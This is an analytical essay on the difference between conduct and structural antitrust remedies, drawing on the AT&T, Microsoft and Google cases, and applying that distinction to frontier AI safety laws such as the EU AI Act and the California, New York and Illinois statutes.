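# Conduct Remedies and Structural Remedies in the Regulation of Frontier AI

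## What antitrust law means by conduct and structural remedies

In antitrust law, a remedy is an order that a court or competition authority makes after a firm has broken the law, or as a condition of letting a merger go ahead. A conduct remedy requires or forbids certain actions by the firm; many lawyers, especially in Europe, call this a behavioural remedy. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns or controls, usually through divestiture, which is the forced sale or spin-off of a business or asset. The same distinction can help sort the laws governments are writing for the most capable AI systems, since a law can regulate how an AI company behaves or how it is structured.

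Frontier developers are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each statute defines the group differently, by computing power or by revenue. These firms are partway along a supply chain. Chip designers such as Nvidia supply the processors, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out data centres full of them, frontier developers use that computing power to train models, and other businesses build applications on the models. Google does all four. Economists call ownership of several stages vertical integration. Much of the safety law aimed at frontier developers concerns model evaluations, which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. A duty to run such tests governs conduct without changing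 the supply chain or who owns it.

### A test for telling the remedies apart

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Policy Guide to Merger Remedies* (2004) gives standard American definitions. A structural remedy is generally a sale of physical assets by the merging firms, while a conduct remedy is usually a set of injunctions that manage or regulate the merged firm's business after the deal. Bougette and Marty (2025), in *The Proper Scope of Antitrust*, add that structural remedies interfere with a firm's property rights and conduct remedies with its freedom of contract.

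A working test gets at the practical difference. Suppose the firm has carried out the order. Does the authority still have to watch how the firm behaves, or have the firm's incentives changed because it no longer owns the asset? Take a company that owns the only gas pipeline into a town and also sells gas there. A court could order it to carry rival sellers' gas on equal terms, and then someone must check, year after year, that it does. Or the court could make the company sell the pipeline to an owner that sells no gas. The new owner earns money from every seller that uses the pipe and has no reason to favour one of them. (It may still overcharge them all, which is a separate problem.)

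The U.S. Department of Justice takes a similar approach. It sometimes lets merging companies fix a competition problem before they close the deal, without a court filing, which lawyers call a fix-it-first remedy. According to the 2004 guide, the department refuses such a remedy if it leaves the merged firm with continuing obligations, such as a contract to supply a rival. It then wants a court decree, so that a judge can punish a breach as contempt.

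Conduct remedies require continued monitoring, which is expensive and can fail. The U.S. Department of Justice identified four drawbacks of these remedies: the direct cost of monitoring; evasion that keeps to the letter of the order, such as cutting quality under a price freeze; the loss of some behaviour that would have helped competition; and rigidity when the market changes. The department's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), withdrawn in 2022, attributed part of the difficulty to requiring a firm to "ignore the profit-maximizing incentives inherent in its integrated structure".

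Divestiture needs supervision too, at least while it is under way. The department has to approve the buyer and make sure the seller does not let the business run down in the meantime. Bougette and Marty argue that structural remedies in general demand significant monitoring and often lead to extensive litigation. Their main precedent is the breakup of the American telephone company AT&T, which went through both a conduct decree and a structural one.

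### AT&T in 1956 and 1984

By the middle of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the Bell System, which combined local and long-distance telephone companies, the equipment manufacturer Western Electric, and the research arm Bell Labs. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) puts AT&T's share of the country's long-distance facilities at 98 percent and its share of local facilities at 85 percent. AT&T's telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, so an outside manufacturer had almost nobody to sell to. In 1949 the government sued to have Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing firms.

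The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a breakup, and the case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that binds the parties as a court order. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had cross-licensing agreements with it, and to license later patents at reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree also had some structural effect. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that AT&T had agreed to divest some activities outside its regulated telephone business, including private communications systems. But AT&T kept both Western Electric and the telephone companies that bought from it.

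To measure the decree's effect, Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with other patents from the same year and technology class that had attracted as many citations before the lawsuit. The decree freed 7,820 patents, and over the next five years other companies' citations of Bell patents rose by 17 percent relative to the comparison group. Small and young firms accounted for most of the increase. But they found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's inventions to make a telephone, but the Bell companies refused to connect a telephone that Western Electric had not made. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, and Watzinger and colleagues infer continued exclusion partly from the historical record. Still, the pattern fits the working test, because the decree gave outsiders the technology but left AT&T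 with both the power and the motive to shut them out of the market.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. The government sought divestiture because AT&T could use revenue from its monopoly services to subsidise its competitive ones, and could use its control of the network to hinder rivals' access (Congressional Research Service, 1984). The parties settled in January 1982, and Judge Harold Greene approved an amended version that August.

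The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the terms of the AT&T breakup in its *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), which replaced a 1956 judgment. AT&T had 18 months to give its local telephone companies the facilities, staff and technical information they needed to operate alone, to end their supply contracts with Western Electric, and to spin off their shares to AT&T's own shareholders. It could never buy the companies back. When the breakup took effect in 1984, AT&T gave up 22 local companies, which became seven regional companies. The 22 had about $115 billion in assets, three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking Connection*.

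The 1984 breakup of AT&T changed incentives in a way the 1956 decree had not. A rival long-distance carrier needed the local network to reach its customers, and before 1984 it had to get that connection from AT&T, its competitor. Afterwards it dealt with a local company that gained nothing when AT&T won a long-distance customer. Rival equipment manufacturers likewise dealt with local companies that gained nothing when AT&T sold telephone equipment.

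The local companies were still monopolies, though, and one that moved into long-distance service would have had the same motive and power to impede competitors that AT&T had had. So the court added orders about conduct to the divestiture. The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. They could not discriminate in purchasing or in technical standards. They could not offer long-distance or information services, or manufacture equipment, until they showed there was no substantial possibility that they could use their local monopoly to impede competition in the new market. The court kept jurisdiction over the divestiture and these orders, and the Justice Department could inspect the companies' books.

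Supervision therefore went on for years. The department had promised to report to the court every three years on whether the limits on the local companies' business were still necessary, as Judge Stephen Williams recalled in a later appeal. By 1987 Judge Greene was ruling on motions that together sought to remove them all. So it makes sense to apply the working test to each provision of a decree separately. The spin-off was structural because, once the shares had changed hands, nobody had to check whether AT&T was favouring itself through the local networks, which it no longer ran. The equal-access duty was a conduct remedy. The limits on lines of business lie somewhere between. Like a divestiture, they prevent a bad incentive from arising, but a court has to enforce the boundary, which kept moving in telecommunications.

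### Remedies that are hard to classify

Compulsory licensing is the mixed form closest to divestiture. In 2004 the U.S. Department of Justice treated the licensing of intellectual property as a way to change market structure by creating new competitors, but its 2011 guide listed mandatory licensing among the conduct remedies. The effect of a licence depends largely on its terms. A licensee that has paid in full can act independently, while one that pays a royalty on each unit stays tied to the licensor. The royalty also tends to push up the licensee's prices, which is why the department said in 2004 that it generally insists on licences paid in full. The 1956 decree contained both kinds of term. The free licences on old patents needed little supervision, but for later patents somebody had to decide what royalty was reasonable.

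Functional separation means that one owner keeps two businesses but runs them as distinct units, with their own managers, staff and accounts. It doesn't change the owner's incentives, because the owner still profits from both. The 1982 AT&T decree included a step of this kind. The local companies first had to separate their local-network facilities, personnel and books from everything else, and if the plan had stopped there, AT&T would still have collected the profits of both sides. The closest equivalent in merger practice is the hold-separate order, which keeps a business apart from its parent until a buyer takes over. The U.S. Department of Justice regards such orders as necessary but doubts that they fully preserve competition, because managers who answer to the same owner are unlikely to compete hard with each other.

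An internal firewall is a narrower remedy that stops one part of a company from passing information to another, without changing the company's ownership. When the defence contractor Northrop Grumman made an acquisition in 2002, the department required a firewall between the unit that built satellite payloads and the unit that competed to build whole satellites. Such orders are rare because the department has to work out in advance which information matters and then monitor whether it leaks, and because a firewall may destroy the efficiency that justified the merger.

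Duties to give rivals access belong near the conduct end, although their purpose is often structural, to bring new competitors into a market. The owner keeps the asset and still has a reason to favour its own business. If a supplier buys one of its three customers and promises to charge all three the same price, for example, it can set that price high. The price is only an entry in the company's internal accounts for the customer it owns, but a real expense for the other two. The supplier can also deliver late to those two or send them worse goods. Some access duties come closer to a temporary transfer of the asset. In 2007 the French electricity company EDF settled a competition case by giving new entrants a share of its nuclear output at a set price for a fixed period. Bougette and Marty recount that the French legislature wrote that arrangement into law in 2010 and extended it for fifteen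 years.

### From remedies to regulation

The French example also crosses the line between remedies and regulation. A remedy responds to a particular violation, settled allegation or merger under review. (Both AT&T decrees were settlements, and AT&T admitted nothing in 1982.) Regulation applies in advance to everyone who fits a description. A conduct rule is a duty on behaviour that a legislature or regulator sets in this way. The European Union's Digital Markets Act consists largely of such rules, many of which echo earlier antitrust decisions. They bind a large platform for as long as it is officially designated a gatekeeper, whether or not it has broken competition law.

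Regulation can also govern ownership. A legislature can enact structural separation, which bans one firm from owning businesses at two specified stages of a supply chain, even if no firm has broken the law. The broader term "structural measure" covers any legal step that changes the number, ownership or integration of firms, with or without a violation. Usage is not settled. In *Addressing Big Tech's Market Power*, Lambert (2022) places structural separation under "ex ante conduct rules" because he sorts policies by when and how government intervenes. Bans on ownership are structural if policies are sorted by what they act on.

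Applying the distinction to AI law is therefore an analogy. A testing law binds a frontier developer without any accusation of wrongdoing, and its purpose is to prevent accidents and misuse, whatever the state of competition. But AI rules also differ in what they act on, and the working test can be applied to them. A duty to evaluate a model acts on behaviour, and somebody has to keep checking that the developer does it properly. A ban on cloud companies owning frontier developers would act on ownership and change who profits from a model's release.

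Antitrust remedies depend on a finding of wrongdoing, which does not carry over to AI safety regulation. The U.S. Department of Justice wants a "close, logical nexus" between remedy and violation, and it treats the harm as the limit of what it may ask for. A legislature that restructures an industry for safety has no violation to measure its response against. It also lacks antitrust's baseline. A merger remedy aims only to restore the competition that existed before the deal, but the AI industry has no earlier, safe state for a court to restore. The goals of competition and safety may even conflict. Antitrust authorities break up companies to get more independent rivals, and a safety regulator might conclude that there are already too many.

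## How the two kinds of remedy have performed, and why courts seldom order breakups

In the United States, the choice between conduct and structural remedies depends heavily on how the case arose. Antitrust agencies usually ask for a divestiture when a merger threatens competition. When a firm has illegally protected an existing monopoly, judges have mostly ordered it to change its conduct rather than break it up. Both practices have reasons and some evidence behind them, though less evidence than one might expect.

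### Mergers

The preference for structural remedies in merger cases goes back to *United States v. du Pont* (1961). Du Pont, a chemical company that sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, had bought about 23 percent of the carmaker between 1917 and 1919. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the shareholding violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars mergers and share purchases that may lessen competition. The trial judge then let du Pont keep the shares and the dividends, but took away most of its votes and forbade it to influence General Motors. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and ordered du Pont to give up the shares. The majority called divestiture the "surer, cleaner remedy" and expected that policing an injunction would draw judges and the government deeper into private business. It reasoned that undoing a purchase is the natural remedy when the purchase itself is the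 violation, and that hardship to the owner is no reason to refuse divestiture if nothing milder will work.

The Justice Department's 2004 guide adopted the same preference as policy, for much the same reasons. Its 2011 guide was more favorable to conduct remedies, particularly for vertical mergers, in which a company combines with its supplier or customer. These firms do not compete with each other, so there is often no overlapping business to sell. Earlier that year the department had let Comcast take control of NBCUniversal, and Google buy the airfare software company ITA, in return for promises about conduct.

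The 2020 manual reversed course. A conduct remedy could stand alone only if four conditions held:

- the merger would bring significant efficiencies that the firms could not achieve without it;
- a structural remedy was not possible;
- the conduct remedy would completely cure the harm to competition;
- the department could enforce it effectively.

Few mergers could meet all four.

After the department withdrew the manual in 2022, President Biden's appointees generally preferred suing to stop a merger over settling. In May 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, wrote that his agency would settle more readily. He still preferred structural settlements and wanted to treat behavioural ones with caution. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*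 (2026), American authorities were increasingly favouring conduct remedies and negotiated settlements. Part of the evidence for that shift, though, is Google's advertising case, in which the department asked for a breakup and a judge refused. The agencies' stated policy still seems to favour structural remedies in mergers, but they seem to follow it less in practice. The head of the department's Antitrust Division also stepped down in February 2026, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July.

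### What follow-up studies have found

Agencies rarely check whether a remedy worked. The largest American review, *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), covered 89 merger orders. FTC staff did case studies of 50 of them, interviewing the buyers of divested businesses, the merged firms, competitors and customers, and collecting sales figures. For the others, which were in industries the commission knew well, such as supermarkets, funeral homes and pharmaceuticals, staff relied on questionnaires and information available without interviews. A remedy counted as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years.

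The staff judged that more than 80 percent of the orders in the 50 case studies had maintained or restored competition. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded. Sales of selected assets, such as a product line or a few plants, succeeded about 70 percent of the time in mergers between competitors that the commission had reviewed before they closed. Some buyers of selected assets had trouble because the package left out something they needed or because they had too little chance to inspect it beforehand. Others struggled to take over back-office functions from the seller.

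The commission was evaluating its own orders, and most of them involved divestiture, so the study is a poor basis for comparing structural and conduct remedies. It gives better evidence that divestiture works best when the business being sold is already a functioning company. An earlier FTC study, of orders from the early 1990s, had similar results. This finding matters for the big technology cases, in which the government has asked judges to order the sale of units that share staff, software and data centres with the rest of the company.

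John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015). He collected published studies of prices after individual mergers and grouped the mergers by how the agencies had treated them. On average, prices rose even where the agencies had imposed a remedy, and they rose more after conduct remedies than after divestitures. If these findings are right, divestitures work better than conduct remedies, but neither reliably protects customers from higher prices.

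In a 2016 review of the book, Michael Vita and David Osinski, both at the FTC, objected that Kwoka's sample was small and came largely from a few industries. They also faulted him for averaging the results without the standard errors needed to tell a real difference from chance. Kwoka defended his conclusions in a 2017 reply. Better statistics would not change the fact that agencies do not assign remedies at random. They have tended to use conduct remedies where no clean divestiture was available, so prices might have risen more after those mergers whatever the agencies had ordered. Kwoka's ranking fits the theory that incentives matter, but it is weak evidence of how much the two kinds of remedy differ.

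### The Microsoft test

Monopolization cases follow a different precedent. In the 1990s Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. It saw the Netscape browser and the Java programming technology as threats to Windows, and it closed off the main routes by which they could reach users. In 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft split into an operating-system company and an applications company. The following year, in *United States v. Microsoft*, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the main finding that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the breakup order. The trial judge had held no evidentiary hearing on remedies and had not adequately explained his choice.

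The appeals court also set a stricter standard of proof for structural remedies. To establish a violation, the government has to show only that the conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to keeping the monopoly. The court accepted this lower standard because nobody can reconstruct how Netscape would have fared in a fair market, and it thought the wrongdoer should bear that uncertainty. For a breakup, it required "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the market power.

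American law allows a firm to become a monopolist by making a better product, so a breakup is hard to justify if most of the firm's dominance came from lawful success. This problem hardly arises in merger cases, because the acquisition is both the violation and the source of the added power. The appeals court also noted that a merged firm can often be split into the companies that formed it, while a company that grew as one unit has no such dividing line. AT&T agreed to its 1984 breakup, so no court had to decide how much of its dominance came from lawful success.

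### The Google search ruling

Judge Amit Mehta applied the test in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025). A year earlier he had found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search by paying phone makers, carriers and browser developers to make its search engine their exclusive default. The Justice Department and a group of states asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and also its Android operating system if competition had not increased substantially after five years.

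Google argued that the government had to prove "but-for" causation, meaning that Google would have lost its dominance without the illegal contracts. Mehta rejected that reading of *Microsoft*. Even Google's economist did not claim to know what the market would have looked like without the contracts. But Mehta held that the government had also failed the looser test. He accepted a strong inference that the contracts had helped significantly to preserve the monopoly, but the quality of Google's search engine, its investment, its strategic foresight and its brand had helped too. After two full trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's position to illegal conduct to justify a forced sale.

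Mehta also thought that selling Chrome was a poor fit for the violation. Searches through Chrome's default setting make up about 20 percent of the American total, but he had not held it illegal for Google to own a browser or to favour its own search engine there. More than 80 percent of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, the only market at issue. Chrome also depends on Google for sign-in, data storage, security, finance and human resources, and Mehta was highly skeptical that a new owner could replace all this without making the product worse. When the government quoted *du Pont*, he answered that *du Pont* concerned an illegal purchase of shares, while Google had built Chrome itself. He added that outside merger cases, courts had ordered divestiture only after deciding that milder remedies would probably fail, and the plaintiffs had not shown that they would fail here.

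Instead, he banned exclusive contracts and limited default deals to one year. Google must share some of its search index and user data with qualifying competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. A technical committee helps enforce the judgment, which lasts six years.

Judge Mehta refused to ban Google's payments to distributors, which had come to more than $26 billion in 2021. He reasoned that many distributors would keep Google as the default even without the payments, and Google would save the money. The dispute also shows that a structural remedy is not always stronger than a conduct remedy. The government's own economist estimated that selling Chrome would move 7 percent of the market from Google to its rivals, while a payment ban, which is a conduct remedy, could move 31 percent, though Mehta found the larger figure too speculative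 to rely on.

Carrying out the order has been slow. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to issue a further opinion, 95 pages long, on the wording of the judgment. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but Google had shared no data by late May, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The five-member technical committee had yet to set licence terms, privacy safeguards or the criteria for which companies qualify. Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that in November the committee was advising the judge on whether generative AI companies could receive Google's search results without using them to support their chatbots' answers.

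Both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the ruling that it broke the law and, even if that ruling stands, to spare it from sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) describes a brief in which the government alleges one legal error, the lower court's refusal to ban Google from paying to be the default. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes the states' argument that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The government's main demand on appeal is therefore a tougher conduct remedy. The parties asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Koenig's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (2026).

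### The Google ad tech ruling

The advertising case gave the government a better chance of winning a breakup. It concerned two products that websites use to sell advertising space. Google's ad server, DFP, chooses which advertisement a visitor sees, and its ad exchange, AdX, runs the auction in which advertisers bid for the space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, held that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in both markets and illegally tied the products together. Google had entered the business by buying companies, notably DoubleClick in 2008, but Brinkema did not find those purchases anticompetitive in themselves.

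The government asked for a sale of AdX, publication of the code DFP uses to pick the winning bid, and a later sale of the rest of DFP if other measures failed. In its brief before the remedies trial, the Department of Justice (2025) said the root of the problem was Google's common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords, its tool for advertisers. Government lawyers warned that if Google kept everything, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways too hard to detect, according to the Associated Press story *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, carried by Boston 25 News. This is the standard argument for structural remedies. An auction takes a fraction of a second, and a supervisor who sees only the results may not notice that the auctioneer has favoured itself.

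Brinkema refused all three requests in September 2026. The National Law Review quotes her conclusion that structural remedies were "neither realistic nor needed". She applied the *Microsoft* test and found that lawful causes had contributed substantially to Google's position. These included the advertisers that Google Search brings to AdWords, acquisitions that regulators had cleared, and years of investment. She acknowledged that her finding of illegally acquired monopolies made the question "arguably closer" than in the search case, but noted that no court had ordered divestiture where the violation was tying integrated technology products.

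Much of her reasoning was practical. The National Law Review reports that the government had not identified a viable buyer for AdX, which is embedded in Google infrastructure of more than 100 million lines of code. Comparable migrations had taken five to eight years, while Google could fully implement the conduct remedies within 15 months. Publishing DFP's auction code would not help small websites much, because a single function relies on a daily computation that takes 4,000 machines ten hours. Appeals would have widened the difference in timing between the two kinds of remedy. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* estimated in advance that a full round of appeals could take 18 to 30 months and push any structural remedy well into 2028.

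The conduct remedies are extensive. Google may no longer require websites to use AdX to get DFP, or DFP to get AdX. It must send real-time AdX bids to rival ad servers on the same terms as DFP, and connect both products to Prebid, an open-source system for collecting bids from several exchanges. Websites can again set different minimum prices on different exchanges, a change the plaintiffs' expert expected to cut Google's 20 percent fee to about 16.6 percent. A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will check compliance, with help from a technical committee and an internal compliance officer. The order will run for six years, though the government wanted fifteen.

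Brinkema did not think that distrust of Google was enough to justify a forced sale. Courts presume that companies will obey their orders, and she expected the threat of contempt penalties and private lawsuits to make Google comply. According to Google's post-trial brief, the government's lead economist conceded under her questioning that divestiture would be unnecessary if the conduct remedies were well designed and well enforced.

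The final terms took longer than the 30 days Brinkema had allowed for a joint proposal. In early October, the two sides still disagreed over how quickly Google must make the changes and who will monitor it (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). They were still working through the judgment in mid-November (Digiday, *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over*). Google has said it will appeal the finding that it broke the law. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory but was still considering its options, so it could also appeal.

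### The critics' replies

Barry Lynn, director of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, has called both rulings cowardice. In Hendrix (2026), *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, he argues that the judges wrote strong decisions against Google and then lost their nerve when asked to act on them. His claim about the judges' motives is hard to test, and it leaves out the *Microsoft* standard. That precedent bound Mehta, and Brinkema, who sits in a different circuit, chose to follow it.

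In the same discussion, Mihir Kshirsagar, a former state enforcer who runs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic, puts more of the responsibility on the enforcers. He says they concentrated on proving the violation and did not recruit enough engineers to answer Google's claim that separation was nearly impossible. He finds that claim odd from a company that advertises how well its AI rewrites software. There is some support for his view in an internal Google study called Project Sunday. AdExchanger's *DOJ v. Google* reports that the study found it feasible to spin off AdX and DFP, and estimated that divesting DFP would take about four years. That estimate, which came from the people who run the system, is still long but shorter than the migrations Brinkema used for comparison.

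Even if better engineering evidence had shown that Google's exchange can survive on its own, the government would still have lost under *Microsoft*, because that evidence could not have shown that Google owed its dominance to illegal conduct.

In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) argues that Brinkema's opinion played down the plaintiffs' evidence that Google replaced one abusive policy with another whenever customers objected, and that it had violated remedies ordered by competition authorities abroad. Montoya also thinks Brinkema demanded a buyer too early. Interested companies had testified, but they could not commit to a purchase before inspecting the business, and buyers rarely do. Finally, Montoya argues that the remedies' six-year term is too short because setting up enforcement will take up part of the first year. The criticism about evasion seems the most serious,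 because a firm's record under earlier orders is about the best evidence a judge can get on whether it will obey the next one.

Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, called Mehta's opinion careful and argued that he was right not to order a breakup. Government agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In November 2025, the FTC failed to force Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but the judge in that case found no current monopoly and so never had to choose a remedy.

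### What the choice turns on

Apart from the rules on causation, which are specific to antitrust, the choice of remedy depends on the cost of supervision, the firm's incentive to evade, how much the authority knows, and how hard a mistake is to undo.

Supervision is easy when a breach is easy to see. For example, anyone who reads Google's contracts can tell whether they are exclusive. Supervision is more difficult when the order requires the firm to build something or to run a complicated system fairly. The conduct decree that replaced the Microsoft breakup was supposed to end in 2007, but the court extended it until 2011, largely because Microsoft was slow to produce usable technical documents for other companies. The search committee's unfinished work on data sharing is a similar case. With divestiture, most of the burden comes early, and it can be large when the business has never operated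 alone.

Whether a firm evades a conduct remedy depends on what it can gain, how likely it is to get caught and what penalty it would face. The remedy can work if the forbidden behaviour earns little or leaves obvious traces. It is weakest when the firm can earn billions by favouring its own business and the evidence is inside its software, so the monitor's access to Google's source code matters a great deal. Penalties also have to come soon enough to deter evasion. Brinkema relied partly on private lawsuits, but the first private trial over Google's advertising technology has been delayed from April to October 2027, according to Koenig's *Google Gets Gannett, Daily Mail Ad Tech Trial Delayed* (2026).

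Both kinds of remedy require the authority to understand the firm. To write a good conduct order, it has to anticipate how the firm might evade it. To order a divestiture, it has to know where to divide the firm and whether each part can survive. Google understood its systems better than the government did, which made both tasks harder, but the gap hurt the case for divestiture more because the government had to prove that a sale would work. An authority needs to know much less when it can order the sale of an existing, self-contained company, which may partly explain why such sales did so well in the FTC's study.

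Conduct remedies are usually easier to reverse than breakups. A judge can amend an order that turns out badly, or let it expire, but if Google sold Chrome and the browser's engineers left, nobody could put the old business back together. That is a good reason for caution when the evidence is weak. But an ineffective conduct order can also do permanent damage, because some rivals may close during the six years it is in force and never reopen.

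## What AI testing laws change and what they leave unchanged

Governments have so far relied on conduct rules to make frontier AI safer. Most of these rules are testing mandates, which create a legal duty to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to publish a plan for doing so and follow it. These mandates avoid the causation problem that defeated proposals to break up Google, but they don't avoid the problem of supervision.

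### What each law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Most duties under their laws apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement.

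| Regime | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
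| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Write a safety framework; send the EU's AI Office a report on each model | July 2025 | None of its own; signing is one way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Large developers; lighter duties for others above 10^26 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
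| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | Meet criteria of competence and independence; report every year | State must set the criteria by January 2028 | Loss of the designation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours and disclose major owners | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Much as in New York, plus an independent audit every year | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in New York |
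| White House Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Set up internal controls, an oversight team, outside audits and a board committee | September 2026 | None |

The state laws are very similar. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats long passages of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model that three states now share, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the texts better. A developer that already complies in New York has to add little in Illinois apart from the audit, which has no counterpart in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing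 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Testing a model and following a plan

The EU Act requires a provider to test its model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The provider must also mitigate the risks it finds.

The American statutes require a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's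 control. The developer must follow its own framework, but the statutes don't specify any test it must run or any result that would bar a release.

How strict these laws are therefore depends on what each developer writes in its framework. Skipping a two-week trial by outside biologists is a violation if the framework promises one, but the state can enforce only an internal review if that is all the framework promises. New York's wording is slightly tougher because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

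*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The legal claim holds for the state statutes but goes too far for Europe, where the duty to mitigate does not depend on the developer's plan. The Code of Practice does, however, leave signatories considerable room to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

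A published plan still constrains developers somewhat. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from developer-written documentation to independent verification. But the auditor verifies compliance with the statute, which includes following the framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a poor framework could pass its audit.

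The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" but expressly does not require developers to hire one, or undergo an audit, to operate in the state. A developer that volunteers gets some help in court, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

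The federal government has no comparable statute. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026); an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, informal pressure may be delaying more models than any statute does. But the group is campaigning for a formal system, so its claim needs independent support.

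### A market with three developers

Consider a market with three frontier developers, called Alder, Birch and Cedar. A cloud company owns 30 percent of Alder and rents it all its processors. A second cloud company has the same arrangement with Birch. Cedar has no large shareholder and rents processors from both cloud companies. All three developers are large enough for the full Illinois law, and Alder has just trained a new model. In 2028 the law might work like this:

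1. Alder's framework promises to test every new model for the ability to break into computer networks. The new model turns out to be good at it and crosses a threshold that Alder set in advance.
2. The framework calls for extra safeguards above that threshold. Alder trains the model to refuse such requests, limits the most capable version to vetted customers, and postpones the release by six weeks.
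3. By the day of release, Alder publishes a report that summarises the assessment, its results and the part that outside evaluators played.
4. Alder's engineers have been using the model in the meantime. Every three months Alder sends the state's emergency management agency a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.
5. The annual auditor discovers that Alder skipped one of its promised tests. Alder has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general sues, and Alder pays a penalty of up to $1 million.

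The law has affected the release date, the safeguards, the public record and, slightly, Alder's finances. The market still has three developers with the same suppliers, and the same cloud companies own the same shares of Alder and Birch. Alder's part-owner still profits from an early release through both its shares and the processors it rents out. The law would have worked the same way if one cloud company had owned all three developers.

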